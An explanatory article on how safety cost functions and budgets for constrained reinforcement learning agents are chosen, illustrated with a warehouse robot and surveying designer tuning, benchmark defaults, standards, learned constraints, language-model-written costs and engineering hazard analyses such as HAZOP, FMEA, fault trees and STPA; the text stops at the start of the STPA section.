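# Where safety cost functions for learning agents should come from

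## What does a constrained learner have to be told?

Reinforcement learning is a way of training software, called an agent, by trial and error. At each step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The rule by which the agent picks actions is its policy, usually a neural network, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds another number, the cost, which measures how unsafe a step was, and a budget, which limits how much cost the policy may accumulate. Most research in the area is about how to learn a good policy once someone has supplied the cost and the budget. Where those two should come from is a separate question, similar to one that safety engineers face whenever they write requirements for an aircraft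 or a chemical plant.

Take a warehouse robot that carries bins along aisles it shares with people. It drives at up to 2 m/s. Its policy picks a new action ten times a second. Its brakes slow it at 2 m/s², and 0.2 s pass before they begin to bite. From full speed it therefore needs

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} + v\,t = \frac{2^2}{2 \times 2} + 2 \times 0.2 = 1.0 + 0.4 = 1.4 \text{ metres}$$

to stop. At half that speed it needs 0.45 metres. The state might hold the robot's position, its speed and the readings of its laser scanner; the action is a speed and a steering angle; the reward is one point for each bin delivered. A policy that maximises this reward alone has no reason to slow down for anybody, except so far as collisions delay the bins.

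### The constrained Markov decision process

The usual mathematical model of such a task is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, and a reward. The constrained version, or CMDP, adds one or more cost functions and a budget for each. The standard reference on CMDPs is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. According to its publisher, Routledge, the book covers a single controller that has several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput, and minimises one cost subject to inequality constraints on the others.

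Those objectives come from telecommunications, where the source of the constraints was clear. Altman's *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks* describes networks in which a session that needs a certain quality of service has a contract with the network that sets the bounds on delay, lost data and throughput. Equipment can count lost packets unambiguously. Safety researchers adopted the mathematics but had no such contract to set the constraints.

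In its present form the problem reads

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, c(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le d .$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, and $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$. The functions $r$ and $c$ assign a reward and a cost to each state and action. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over all the ways events may go when the agent follows $\pi$, so $J_r$ and $J_c$ are the expected totals of reward and cost. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays within the budget $d$. The mathematics works for any function $c$ of states and actions, even a badly chosen one, because nothing in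 the formula ties $c$ to injury or damage.

### How a budget becomes a penalty

The commonest way to solve the problem is to fold the constraint into the objective with a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight $\lambda$ that training adjusts as it goes. The learner improves the policy on

$$J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big),$$

measures the cost of the new policy, and then corrects the weight:

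$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. Suppose the budget is 10, the robot's current policy runs up a cost of 40, and $\eta$ is 0.01. The weight rises by 0.3, and it goes on rising, round after round, for as long as the policy overspends. Danger becomes steadily more expensive in terms of bins until the policy changes. Once the cost drops below 10 the weight starts to fall again.

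This works, though not smoothly. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, note that the weight responds late because it accumulates past violations. In one run with a simulated four-legged robot and a cost limit of 200, cost and weight oscillated throughout training. They damped the oscillations by making the weight also respond to the current size of the violation and its trend, as an industrial controller does. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show that for a fixed policy the exact solution for the weight jumps from zero to its maximum the moment cost crosses the limit $d$, and they replace the jump with a continuous response. The field has become very good at keeping cost to a set limit.

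Replacing the budget with a fixed penalty subtracted from the reward makes the designer choose the size of the penalty, which is hard to get right. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) note in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* that a small penalty may fail to make the agent cautious, and a large one may leave it too timid to explore. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) proposed constrained learning as the standard formalism for safe exploration in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from OpenAI. They explain that no calculation leads from a desired level of safety to the right penalty weight, so the designer can test a weight only by training the agent with it. They add that a fixed weight does not ensure safety during training, even if it eventually produces a safe policy. The multiplier only partly solves this second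 problem, as the oscillations reported by Stooke and colleagues show.

If the warehouse operator doubles the reward for each bin, a fixed penalty loses half its force, and the robot may start to cut corners although nobody has changed the safety settings. Under a constraint, the same policies remain admissible, and the multiplier rises to compensate. Once training settles, the final multiplier works much like a fixed penalty of the same size. But a constraint requires a human to state a tolerable amount of cost, whereas a penalty requires an exchange rate between bins and danger. Ray and colleagues also argue that safety requirements have a saturation point, below which reducing cost further brings no useful gain, and a budget can express that while a penalty cannot.

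### What the algorithm leaves open

A constrained learner needs a cost function and a budget. Before it can run, somebody has to decide which events count as unsafe, how to measure them, how to add up the costs over time, and how large the total may be.

Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks that Ray and colleagues released with their paper, makes it easy to see that someone has to choose which events incur a cost. A robot moves towards a goal, presses buttons or pushes a box among circles it should not enter, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and small moving objects called gremlins. By default, each step costs 1 if the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. Hitting a vase incurs no cost in the easier constrained version of the goal task but does in the harder version, although the vase is equally fragile in both. The paper's own experiments combine all the costs into a single signal,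 so hitting a gremlin counts the same as touching a vase. These choices are sensible for testing algorithms, but training on the tasks gives an algorithm no way to check them.

Measuring whether a requirement has been met involves further decisions. Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, start from plain-language requirements for a cart that balances a pole and must duck under a hanging obstacle. "The pole shall never fall from the cart" becomes a condition that the pole's angle stay below some $\theta_{max}$, and a person has to decide at what angle a pole has fallen. Their cost is 1 when a step violates the requirement and 0 when it does not, so users only need a way to detect violations. This is easy for a cart and a pole, but in an aisle with people in it, detection depends on a scanner that may detect a person late or misclassify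 a person as a trolley.

The rule for adding up costs matters more than its place in the notation suggests. Imagine that the warehouse robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends too close to somebody, and leave discounting aside. One policy spends a single step too close on every trip. Another keeps its distance on ninety-nine trips and spends 100 steps, or ten seconds, bearing down on someone on the hundredth. Both have an expected cost of 1 per trip, and a budget of 1 admits both. Ray and colleagues mention alternatives that would tell them apart:

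- a chance constraint limits the probability that the total exceeds some level;
- a constraint on conditional value at risk limits the average over the worst fraction of outcomes;
- a per-state constraint limits the expected cost in every state separately.

Zhang and colleagues hold that a limit on total cost suits things like energy consumption, but that avoiding accidents calls for a limit at every step. The discount factor is a similar choice, because it sets how much later costs count. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and ten steps a second, a collision ten seconds away counts 37 per cent as much as one now, and a collision a minute away counts about 0.25 per cent as much.

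The learner must also be told its cost budget, which Ray and colleagues define as "a human-selected hyperparameter", meaning that a person sets it before training starts. Safety Gym supplies costs but no budget, because its makers think the system's designer should choose it.

### A literature that starts from the cost

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026), which adapts a hazard analysis method to trained agents, states that constrained methods "require predefined safety specifications". The paper proposes its own way to fill that gap, but the constrained-learning papers support the claim. Berducci and Grosu bound the cost by "a user-provided safety threshold". Zhang and colleagues use the same yes-or-no cost signal and the same threshold of 0.1 for six tasks, which range from a four-legged robot with a speed limit to a car in traffic. Yu and colleagues take their budgets from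 their benchmark's protocol, which sets 5 for three environments and 50 for all the others.

Two recent methods make it easier to change the threshold or the cost function after training. In *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe that most methods that learn from recorded data train for one threshold fixed in advance, while real deployments need several. They build a policy that accepts a new threshold without retraining, but the costs in the recorded data stay the same. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026) find that current methods adapt poorly when the cost function changes. Their method can retrain quickly for a new cost function, but someone still has to notice that the old one is out of date and write its replacement.

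A benchmark needs a fixed cost so that researchers can compare algorithms on it, and a specialist in optimisation may fairly leave the objective to others. But a team that wants to put a robot in a real aisle has to write the constraint itself, and will find very little research on how to do that, although there is a great deal on how to meet a constraint once it is written.

A few researchers reject the assumption that the cost function and budget are known. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, infer both from human judgements of the agent's behaviour. They argue that building constraints that reflect every safety requirement is too expensive and impractical, even with dedicated system engineering. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) goes further, claiming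 that in many settings experts cannot put their constraints into words, so the agent has to learn from what they do. If these claims are right in general, hazard analysis is the wrong place to look for costs. But Li and colleagues base their claim on a citation to earlier work, and capturing every safety requirement is a high standard. An engineer who lists the ten worst things the robot could do falls short of it but still gives the learner information it did not have.

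Ray and colleagues (2019) responded to a related objection, that a designer who can get a reward wrong can also get a cost wrong, so constrained learning only moves the specification problem. They replied that costs can be learned from human data just as rewards can, and that separating the "don'ts" from the "dos" should make the don'ts easier to learn and to reuse across tasks. For example, "do not physically strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building. This argument is plausible, though they call it a conjecture, and it gives a good reason to keep the cost separate from the reward, but it doesn't establish which don'ts a designer should include.

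### Loss, hazard, accident, requirement

Ray and colleagues drew on safety engineering to make their case for constraints. They argued that making a system safe means keeping it away from the circumstances that lead to harm, and that a constraint is the natural way to express this. They borrowed the form of a safety requirement but not the procedures engineers use to arrive at one. Those procedures depend on a few terms with exact meanings.

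A loss is harm to something that stakeholders value. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), the manual for the method that RL-STPA adapts, lists death and injury, property damage, pollution, a failed mission and the leak of sensitive information as examples. An accident is an event that causes a loss, but the handbook uses only the term "loss" because some industries say "mishap" or "adverse event" instead of "accident". A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst surrounding conditions. A safety requirement states what the system must or must not do to prevent a hazard, or to minimize the harm if one arises.

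The handbook's example of a chemical plant shows how these terms relate. The loss is harm to the people who live nearby, and the hazard is the plant releasing toxic chemicals. A release is a hazard even when the wind blows it away from town and nobody is hurt, because the engineers control the plant but not the wind. The accident happens if the wind carries the chemicals into town. The analyst inverts the hazard to get the requirement that the plant must not release toxic chemicals and that, if it does, the operators must detect the release and act on it. A leaking valve is one possible cause of the hazard rather than the hazard itself, and an analyst who starts from the valve is liable to miss the other ways chemicals can get out.

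Two further rules in the *STPA Handbook* are relevant to cost functions. A hazard must be a state that the system should never be in. This excludes "aircraft in flight", even though flying is dangerous, because an aircraft has to fly to be useful. The description of a hazard also may not contain the word "unsafe", because its purpose is to define what unsafe means. A cost function that returns 1 "when the robot behaves unsafely" breaks this rule, and a programmer could not implement it.

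Safety Gym uses "hazard" for the circle on the floor. In the engineers' sense, the hazard would be the robot's presence inside the circle, a condition of the system that its designers can do something about. The engineers' sense suits a cost function $c(s_t, a_t)$, which depends only on the present state and action. The robot can measure its speed and the length of clear floor in front of it, but not whether somebody will step out from behind a shelf in the next second.

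## How are cost functions chosen today?

The warehouse robot can measure its speed and the clear floor ahead, but it cannot work out that those are the quantities to watch, so a person or a procedure has to choose them. Today the choice usually comes from the designer's judgement, a benchmark's defaults, a physical limit or a rule, recordings of experts, labels on recorded behaviour, or a language model. Hazard analysis could be a seventh source, though few teams have used it.

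### The designer's judgement

Most designers write a first version of the cost function from what they know of the task, train an agent, watch what it does, and adjust the numbers until they like the result. The studies of this practice concern rewards rather than costs, but the procedure is the same for both. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) offers its checks for flawed rewards as checks for cost functions too.

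A review of 19 papers on agents that learn to drive found that rewards were often designed by trial and error. Eight of the research teams told the reviewers how they had chosen their reward, and all eight had started from a weighted sum of terms, then adjusted the weights or the terms by trial and error. The terms often described how the designer thought a car should drive instead of the harm to avoid. One paper, for example, penalised lane changes, which discourages a car from moving over for a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners and found that the practice extends beyond driving research, with 92 per cent having designed their latest reward by trial and error.

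Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, more than half of them doctoral students, design a reward function in an hour. The agent moved around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It had to avoid hunger, but could eat only when it was not thirsty. Participants set four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. For 53 per cent of them, the best policy under the submitted reward failed at the task when food and water lay in opposite corners. One participant gave 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty, reasoning that this was better than being both. The agent could then collect 0.3 at almost every step by staying at the water, so its best policy was to keep drinking forever. Most participants (83 per cent) reasoned this way, ranking how good each state was, although the agent maximises total reward.

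Costs add up too, so a designer can make the same mistake when writing a cost function. Suppose the designer assigns the warehouse robot a cost of 1 for each step within stopping distance of a person and 20 for a collision, which ends the trip. Although this looks sensible as a ranking of bad events, the robot takes ten steps a second. Following a slow walker too closely for three seconds therefore costs 30, so on cost alone the robot does better to hit the walker immediately.

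Tuning is also slow. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander to match an expert's preferences between pairs of video clips. Five participants saw the total reward that their weights gave each clip. The other six also saw a score, from −1 to 1, for how well the weights reproduced the expert's choices. Participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average with the score and 50 times without it. Agents trained on the weights of the group with the score touched down on the pad 63 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for the other group. The size of that gap is very uncertain because the groups were small and the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points.

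Those participants also had an advantage that a designer in a warehouse lacks, because the experimenters gave them the eight features and assumed these were enough to describe the task. Tuning cannot add a feature missing from the list. Knox and colleagues point out that omitting an outcome from a reward amounts to being indifferent to it, so a car rewarded only for progress may accelerate and brake harshly because nothing in its reward measures the passengers' comfort.

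Trial and error catches faults that show up in training. Knox and colleagues suspect that this is why they found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers. Trial and error is much worse at catching rare faults, since a hazard that arises once in ten thousand trips will probably never occur while the designer is watching. The tuned numbers may also suit only the algorithm that the designer used. Booth and colleagues could assess this for 22 participants, and 15 of them had tried and dropped a reward that did much better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms.

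### Benchmark defaults

Researchers who want to compare algorithms can use the cost function that comes with a benchmark instead of designing one. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extends the Safety Gym tasks with more robots and more kinds of constraint. Besides the familiar circles, pillars and vases, its tasks include speed limits and walls that a robot must not cross from the safe side. The simulator tracks the position of every object, so detection is perfect and requires no human labour.

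The definitions omit much that would matter outside a simulator. In *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the pillar cost depends only on whether the robot is touching the pillar, so a robot that brushes the pillar slowly incurs the same cost for that step as one that rams it at full speed.

Researchers also give the same hazard different costs. By default, a step inside a marked circle costs 1. *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models* (2022) instead uses

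$$c = \max(0,\; R - d),$$

where $R$ is the circle's radius and $d$ is the robot's distance from its centre. If the radius is 0.2 metres, a robot one centimetre inside the edge pays 0.01 and a robot at the centre pays 0.2, twenty times as much. The default charges both the same. Ji and colleagues describe the speed cost in two ways, as the robot's speed in the main text and as a charge of 1 above a limit in an appendix. Liu, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, allow either a yes-or-no signal or a function of distance, depending on the application.

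It is hard to say whether a cost function should count the steps a robot spends inside a circle or measure how deep it goes, because the circles cause no actual harm to check either cost against. *AutoCost* (2023) describes them as "dangerous (but non-physical) areas". The choice does not matter for a comparison of algorithms, but it matters a lot to a team that copies the default into a product, because it then determines whether the robot prefers a long shallow intrusion or a short deep one.

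### Physical limits, laws and standards

Some costs have a source outside the laboratory, such as a speed limit or the load a motor can bear. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the company Mobileye published in 2017, shows how far this approach can go. It derives a minimum following distance from a bad case: the car in front brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind accelerates throughout its response time and only then brakes, fairly gently. The distance is

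$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right).$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the response time, and $a$ is the most the rear car may accelerate during it. The rear car then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder, and the front car brakes at no more than $b_{\max}$. Take two cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with illustrative values of 1 s for $\rho$, 2 m/s² for $a$, 4 m/s² for $b_{\min}$ and 8 m/s² for $b_{\max}$. The required gap is

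$$20 + 1 + 60.5 - 25 = 56.5 \text{ metres},$$

and a cost function could charge 1 for every step with a smaller gap. With a stationary obstacle in front and no acceleration, the same formula gives the warehouse robot's stopping distance of 1.4 metres.

Unlike a tuned weight, every number in the formula represents something an engineer can measure or dispute, but someone still has to choose the numbers. If the rear car can be relied on to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the gap shrinks to about 36 metres. The formula covers only one hazard, running into the vehicle ahead, and it depends on the sensors measuring both speeds correctly.

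Standards for robots that work near people limit contact force, which benchmark scores can fail to reflect. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, describes a simulated robot that learned to scratch a patient's itch. The robot scored well on the benchmark's own reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. That is enough to cause severe pain, according to the paper, which cites ISO/TS 15066, a specification for collaborative robots. A cost based on that specification would have penalised the contact.

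Regulators' performance figures are less useful as costs. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report the miles driven per disengagement. A disengagement occurs when the autonomous mode switches off or the safety driver takes over. Knox and colleagues report criticisms that this figure ignores how difficult the driving was and how bad the averted outcome would have been. A nervous safety driver who takes over early can worsen the figure while improving the number of miles per collision.

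### Demonstrations

An expert who cannot state a rule may still follow it. Inverse constraint learning uses this: it takes the reward as known and infers the constraint from profitable things that the expert does not do. If an expert's trajectory $\tau_E$ is the best that the constraints allow, then for any other trajectory $\tau$ from the same starting point

$$R(\tau) > R(\tau_E) \;\Rightarrow\; \tau \text{ breaks a constraint},$$

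where $R$ is the total reward. When $R(\tau) \le R(\tau_E)$, nothing follows. The expert may have avoided $\tau$ because it was forbidden, or may simply have had no use for it.

Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, derive a cost function from expert demonstrations. They describe each step of the expert's behaviour by a few measurements, such as position or speed, and fit boxes around the values the expert produced. Everything outside the boxes starts out forbidden, and each step an agent takes there has a cost of 1. They train the agent, record how often it breaks each rule, and then delete the rules it hardly ever breaks. They reason that these are probably not real constraints, because the agent had no incentive to break them.

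In one illustration, an agent crosses a square from the bottom left to the top right, and the experts go along the bottom and then up the right-hand side. The first version has six rules, most of which only exclude the margins of the square. Pruning leaves one rule, which forbids the region that a direct route would cross. A person can read this rule, and nobody had to choose a number for how bad the region was.

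Suppose the warehouse has a loading dock with a one-metre drop in one corner and a safe spare aisle elsewhere, and neither place has deliveries. The human driver whose trips provide the demonstrations never visits either one, so the learned constraint forbids both before pruning. After pruning it probably forbids neither, since the robot gets no reward for visiting them. If the operator later puts a delivery point beside the dock, the robot gets no penalty for driving over the edge.

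Something like this happened when Baert and colleagues moved learned constraints between tasks. In one task the robot drives to a goal, and in the other it pushes a box there; both contain the same kind of forbidden circle. They used a simple two-actuator robot and measured the true cost, with these results:

| Constraints learned from | Task the robot then learned | Reward | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
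| Driving | Driving | 13.9 | 27.9 |
| Pushing | Driving | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Pushing | Pushing | 0.6 | 26.2 |
| Driving | Pushing | 0.6 | 54.5 |

Constraints learned from the pushing task almost stopped the robot from driving to its goal, and constraints learned from the driving task doubled the cost of pushing. The circles were equally forbidden in both tasks, so the learned constraints must also have picked up features of the task. Poor demonstrations explain some of this, because the experts were trained agents that were bad at pushing. A better expert would help with that, but it would still have no reason to visit the dock.

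### Safety labels on recorded behaviour

It is often easier to recognise dangerous driving than to drive well. Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, therefore propose collecting recordings of an agent's behaviour and marking each one safe or unsafe, without any number for how unsafe it was. A neural network learns from the labels which steps were to blame. At each step it estimates a probability $p_t$ that the step is safe, given the current state and action and a summary of what came before, and the probability that the whole trajectory is safe is the product

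$$P(\text{safe}) = \prod_{t=0}^{T} p_t .$$

The product of a hundred steps at 0.999 each is about 0.90. If one step drops to 0.01, the product falls below 0.01. The agent then maximises reward while keeping the average of $P(\text{safe})$ above a chosen level, so the designer has to state an acceptable share of safe trips instead of a budget in arbitrary units.

The summary of earlier steps lets the network learn rules that depend on history, called "non-Markovian" rules. In one of Low and Kumar's tasks, a vehicle may spend no more than 15 per cent of the last 20 steps outside a safe zone. A cost function of the current state cannot express this rule unless the state includes the history. Low and Kumar tested the method on nine control tasks, with a target of 90 per cent safe trajectories in their main experiments. The agents learned to follow rules they could infer only from the labels,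 while unconstrained agents received more reward but broke the rules.

In those experiments, a script that knew the rule labelled about 400,000 trajectories per task. A person taking ten seconds for each would need some 1,100 hours. People might manage with far fewer labels, but unlike a script, they would also disagree with one another. The recordings contained plenty of unsafe behaviour because they came from an agent that was learning without any constraint. Collecting them this way is acceptable in simulation but not in an aisle with people in it.

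Even a dataset this large may contain no examples of a rare hazard. If a dangerous event happens in one trajectory in a million, there is about a 67 per cent chance that 400,000 independent recordings will not include it. The trained network classified 97 to 99 per cent of trajectories correctly, but a network could reach that accuracy while missing every instance of such a rare event.

### Language models that write the cost

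A language model can write a cost function as program code from a description of the task. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *E2CFD*, believed theirs to be the first work to use one for this purpose. AutoCost had already searched for costs automatically, by an evolutionary procedure. E2CFD works in rounds:

1. The model reads a description of the task, the safety requirement and the code of the original reward and cost, and writes several candidate cost functions. People add some rough ones of their own.
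2. A filter discards code that does not run, and a human reviewer rejects candidates that plainly contradict the safety requirement.
3. An agent trains briefly with the candidates, and a scoring function, which the language model has also written, grades the results.
4. The scores become weights in a sum of the candidates, and the model receives the best sum so far as the starting point for the next round.

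The framework adds the result to the reward as a penalty, so the agent has no separate budget and the generated function has to determine how heavily danger is weighed against success.

Wang and colleagues tested generated cost functions on one Safety Gym task, in which a simple robot drives to a goal among danger zones that never move. An agent with no safety cost entered a zone 0.22 times per episode. With the best generated cost, the agent never entered one and still reached the goal every time, but the process took 1.6 times as long as ordinary training. Grading the candidate costs early in training cut that to 1.08 times but raised the entry rate to 0.023 per episode. A second scoring function from the same model, applied late, lowered the completion rate to 87 per cent. They also report better overall results than five constrained-learning algorithms and their own hand-written costs.

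This is a good result for a small amount of human work, but three random seeds on one task are weak evidence. The task's hazards were also already defined. The model received the original cost function and had to find a form of it from which an agent would learn well. The experiment did not test whether the model could list the ways a robot could hurt somebody.

Later evidence on this kind of loop comes from work on reward functions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares six published methods in which a language model writes code for a reward, receives feedback on the trained agent's performance, and revises the code. It also tests 30 design choices, only four of which clearly helped. Two of its authors rated videos of the trained agents for whether they had completed the task. Their ratings correlated well with the benchmark's score on table-top manipulation (0.78), but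 poorly on assistive care (0.36) and humanoid robots (0.26). The paper attributes the difference partly to quantities that are hard to see on video, such as contact force.

The robot that pressed on the patient's arm came out of such a loop. It scored well despite the force it used, so further search for a higher score would not necessarily have made it gentler. A loop that writes cost functions also depends on its score, so somebody has to define harm before the loop starts. That person could use a language model to suggest hazards based on text about similar machines, but would then need a way to check the list for gaps.

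In the comparison of sources below, "traceability" means how easily a reader can get from a number in the cost function back to the harm it should prevent.

| Source | Rare hazards | Traceability | Labour | Dependence on past data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's judgement | Only if the designer thinks of them | Poor after tuning | Dozens of adjustments | Low |
| Benchmark defaults | Only those in the simulator | Clear definition, no real harm | Almost none | None |
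| Limits, laws, standards | Good where the rule covers them | Strong | Low once a rule exists | Indirect, through the rule |
| Demonstrations | Only if avoiding them costs the expert reward | Readable rules in some methods, without reasons | Recording experts | High |
| Safety labels | Only if the recordings contain them | Poor: a network holds the rule | High with human labellers | High |
| Language models | Only if the prompt or the model supplies them | Readable code, reasons need checking | Low, plus human review | Through the model's training text |

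## What does a hazard analysis produce?

Most current methods of choosing cost functions can miss a rare hazard. Hazard analysis is a way to search for hazards before they cause harm. Engineers work through a description of the system, ask the same questions about each part, and write down what could go wrong, why, and what would prevent it. The result is a table or diagram for people to read, and someone still has to turn it into a number that a learning agent can use.

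Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, report more than 100 such methods in industry, though analysts regularly use only a few. Four are enough to show the main ways of searching. A guide from the German car industry's association, VDA (2025), covers all four and several others.

### HAZOP and SHARD

The hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, came out of the chemical industry in the early 1960s. It starts from a design that shows what should flow between the parts of a system, such as a liquid, a signal or a command. The usual team, according to Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, is five or six people from different disciplines with a leader. They proceed as follows:

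1. Pick a flow and state what the designers intend it to do.
2. Apply each guideword from a list fixed in advance, such as "no", "more", "less", "early" and "late".
3. For each deviation that could really happen, work out its causes and consequences.
4. Record the existing protection and any change that the design needs.

Each deviation becomes a row in a table. In the warehouse, one flow is the speed command that the policy sends to the motor controller ten times a second. The team considers the guideword "late" and identifies an overloaded processor as a possible cause of delay. At full speed, the robot travels another 0.2 metres for every command it misses. In the last column, the team enters a timer that would limit the harm by halting the robot when commands stop arriving.

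HAZOP can miss hazards in a system's intended behaviour. In *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System*, Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues (2023) attribute this to its view of accidents. HAZOP looks for departures from the design's intent, so it assumes that the intended behaviour is safe. If the designers set the speed limit too high, a robot that keeps to the limit shows no deviation.

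SHARD, short for Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design, adapts the procedure to software. Researchers at the University of York developed it in the 1990s. The flows are now pieces of information, and the guidewords describe the ways in which information can be wrong. Suppose the robot's detection software sends the policy a message, "person ahead", with a distance:

- omission: somebody is there, but no message comes;
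- commission: a message comes although the aisle is empty, and the robot brakes for nothing;
- early: the message comes before the detector has enough readings to place the person;
- late: the message comes a second after somebody steps out, by which time the robot has covered 2 metres, more than its stopping distance;
- coarse incorrect value: the distance is −5 metres, which the software can recognise as nonsense and reject;
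- subtle incorrect value: the distance is 3 metres when the person is 1.5 metres away, and nothing about the message looks wrong.

The output has the same form as a HAZOP table. The guidewords make it hard to forget a whole class of error, though the analyst still has to work out the answers.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) examines a system component by component, starting from a list of the parts and their functions. For every part, the analysts list the ways it can fail, find the causes, and trace the effects up to the behaviour of the whole machine. They score each failure for severity, likelihood and how hard it is to detect, often from 1 to 10, and multiply the three scores into a risk priority number. They then propose measures against the failures, usually starting with those that have the highest numbers.

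Take the robot's brake pads. One failure mode is wear, which might halve the deceleration from 2 m/s² to 1 m/s². The stopping distance from full speed then grows from 1.4 metres to

$$\frac{2^2}{2 \times 1} + 2 \times 0.2 = 2.4 \text{ metres}.$$

A team might score this 9 for severity, 4 for likelihood and 3 for detection, which gives 108 out of a possible 1,000. The row would end with an action, such as a weekly brake test.

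The ranking looks more exact than it is. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, note that the scores only put failures in order. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying the scores has no sound meaning. A mild, frequent failure with scores of 3, 8 and 8 gets 192, and so does a grave, rare one with scores of 8, 3 and 8. Raising the severity by one point takes the first to 256 but the second only to 216. A cost function that used these numbers as penalty weights would have the same fault.

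FMEA also considers failures one at a time, as Sulaman and colleagues point out. It can show what happens if the scanner stops working and what happens if the brake sticks, but analyzing combinations of failures requires another method.

### Fault tree analysis

Bell Laboratories devised fault tree analysis in the early 1960s to study the US Air Force's Minuteman missile. It works backwards from a single bad event, called the top event. The analyst asks what could cause it, joins the answers with AND or OR, and repeats the question for each answer until only basic events remain. The analysis produces a tree and a list of minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of basic events that cause the top event.

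Suppose the warehouse robot has a camera as well as its scanner, and either one can trigger the brake. The top event is "the robot fails to stop for a person in its path". It happens if the brake fails, or if the scanner and the camera both miss the person. The minimal cut sets are therefore {brake fails} and {scanner misses, camera misses}. For independent events with probabilities $p$ and $q$,

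$$P(\text{AND}) = p\,q, \qquad P(\text{OR}) = 1 - (1-p)(1-q).$$

With illustrative chances per encounter of 1 in 100,000 for the brake, 1 in 1,000 for the scanner and 1 in 100 for the camera, the result is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-5})(1 - 10^{-3} \times 10^{-2}) \approx 2 \times 10^{-5},$$

or one failure in 50,000 encounters.

That figure depends heavily on the scanner and camera failing independently, but dust in the aisle blinds both. If the camera misses half of the people the scanner misses, the probability of the second cut set rises from 0.00001 to 0.0005, and the total rises about 25-fold, to roughly one failure in 2,000 encounters.

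A learned policy is hard to represent in the tree. Leveson and Thomas object in their handbook that such calculations treat failures as random, although software and people do not fail randomly. A policy that fails to recognise a crouching person may fail in much the same way every time. Its failure rate then depends mostly on how often people crouch in the aisle, which changes with the work they do there. The tree also covers only the causes of its top event. This one leaves out a load falling on somebody because nobody chose that as the top event.

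### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Nancy Leveson of MIT developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for accidents in which no part fails. The STPA handbook gives the Mars Polar Lander as an example. Sensors in its legs were meant to report touchdown so that the software could shut off the engines. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but nobody had put it in the software's requirements. Although neither the sensors nor the software had failed, the software treated the false signals as a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

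STPA therefore treats safety as a control problem. A team can begin before the design is complete, because the analysis needs only a rough sketch of who or what gives commands to what. It has four steps.

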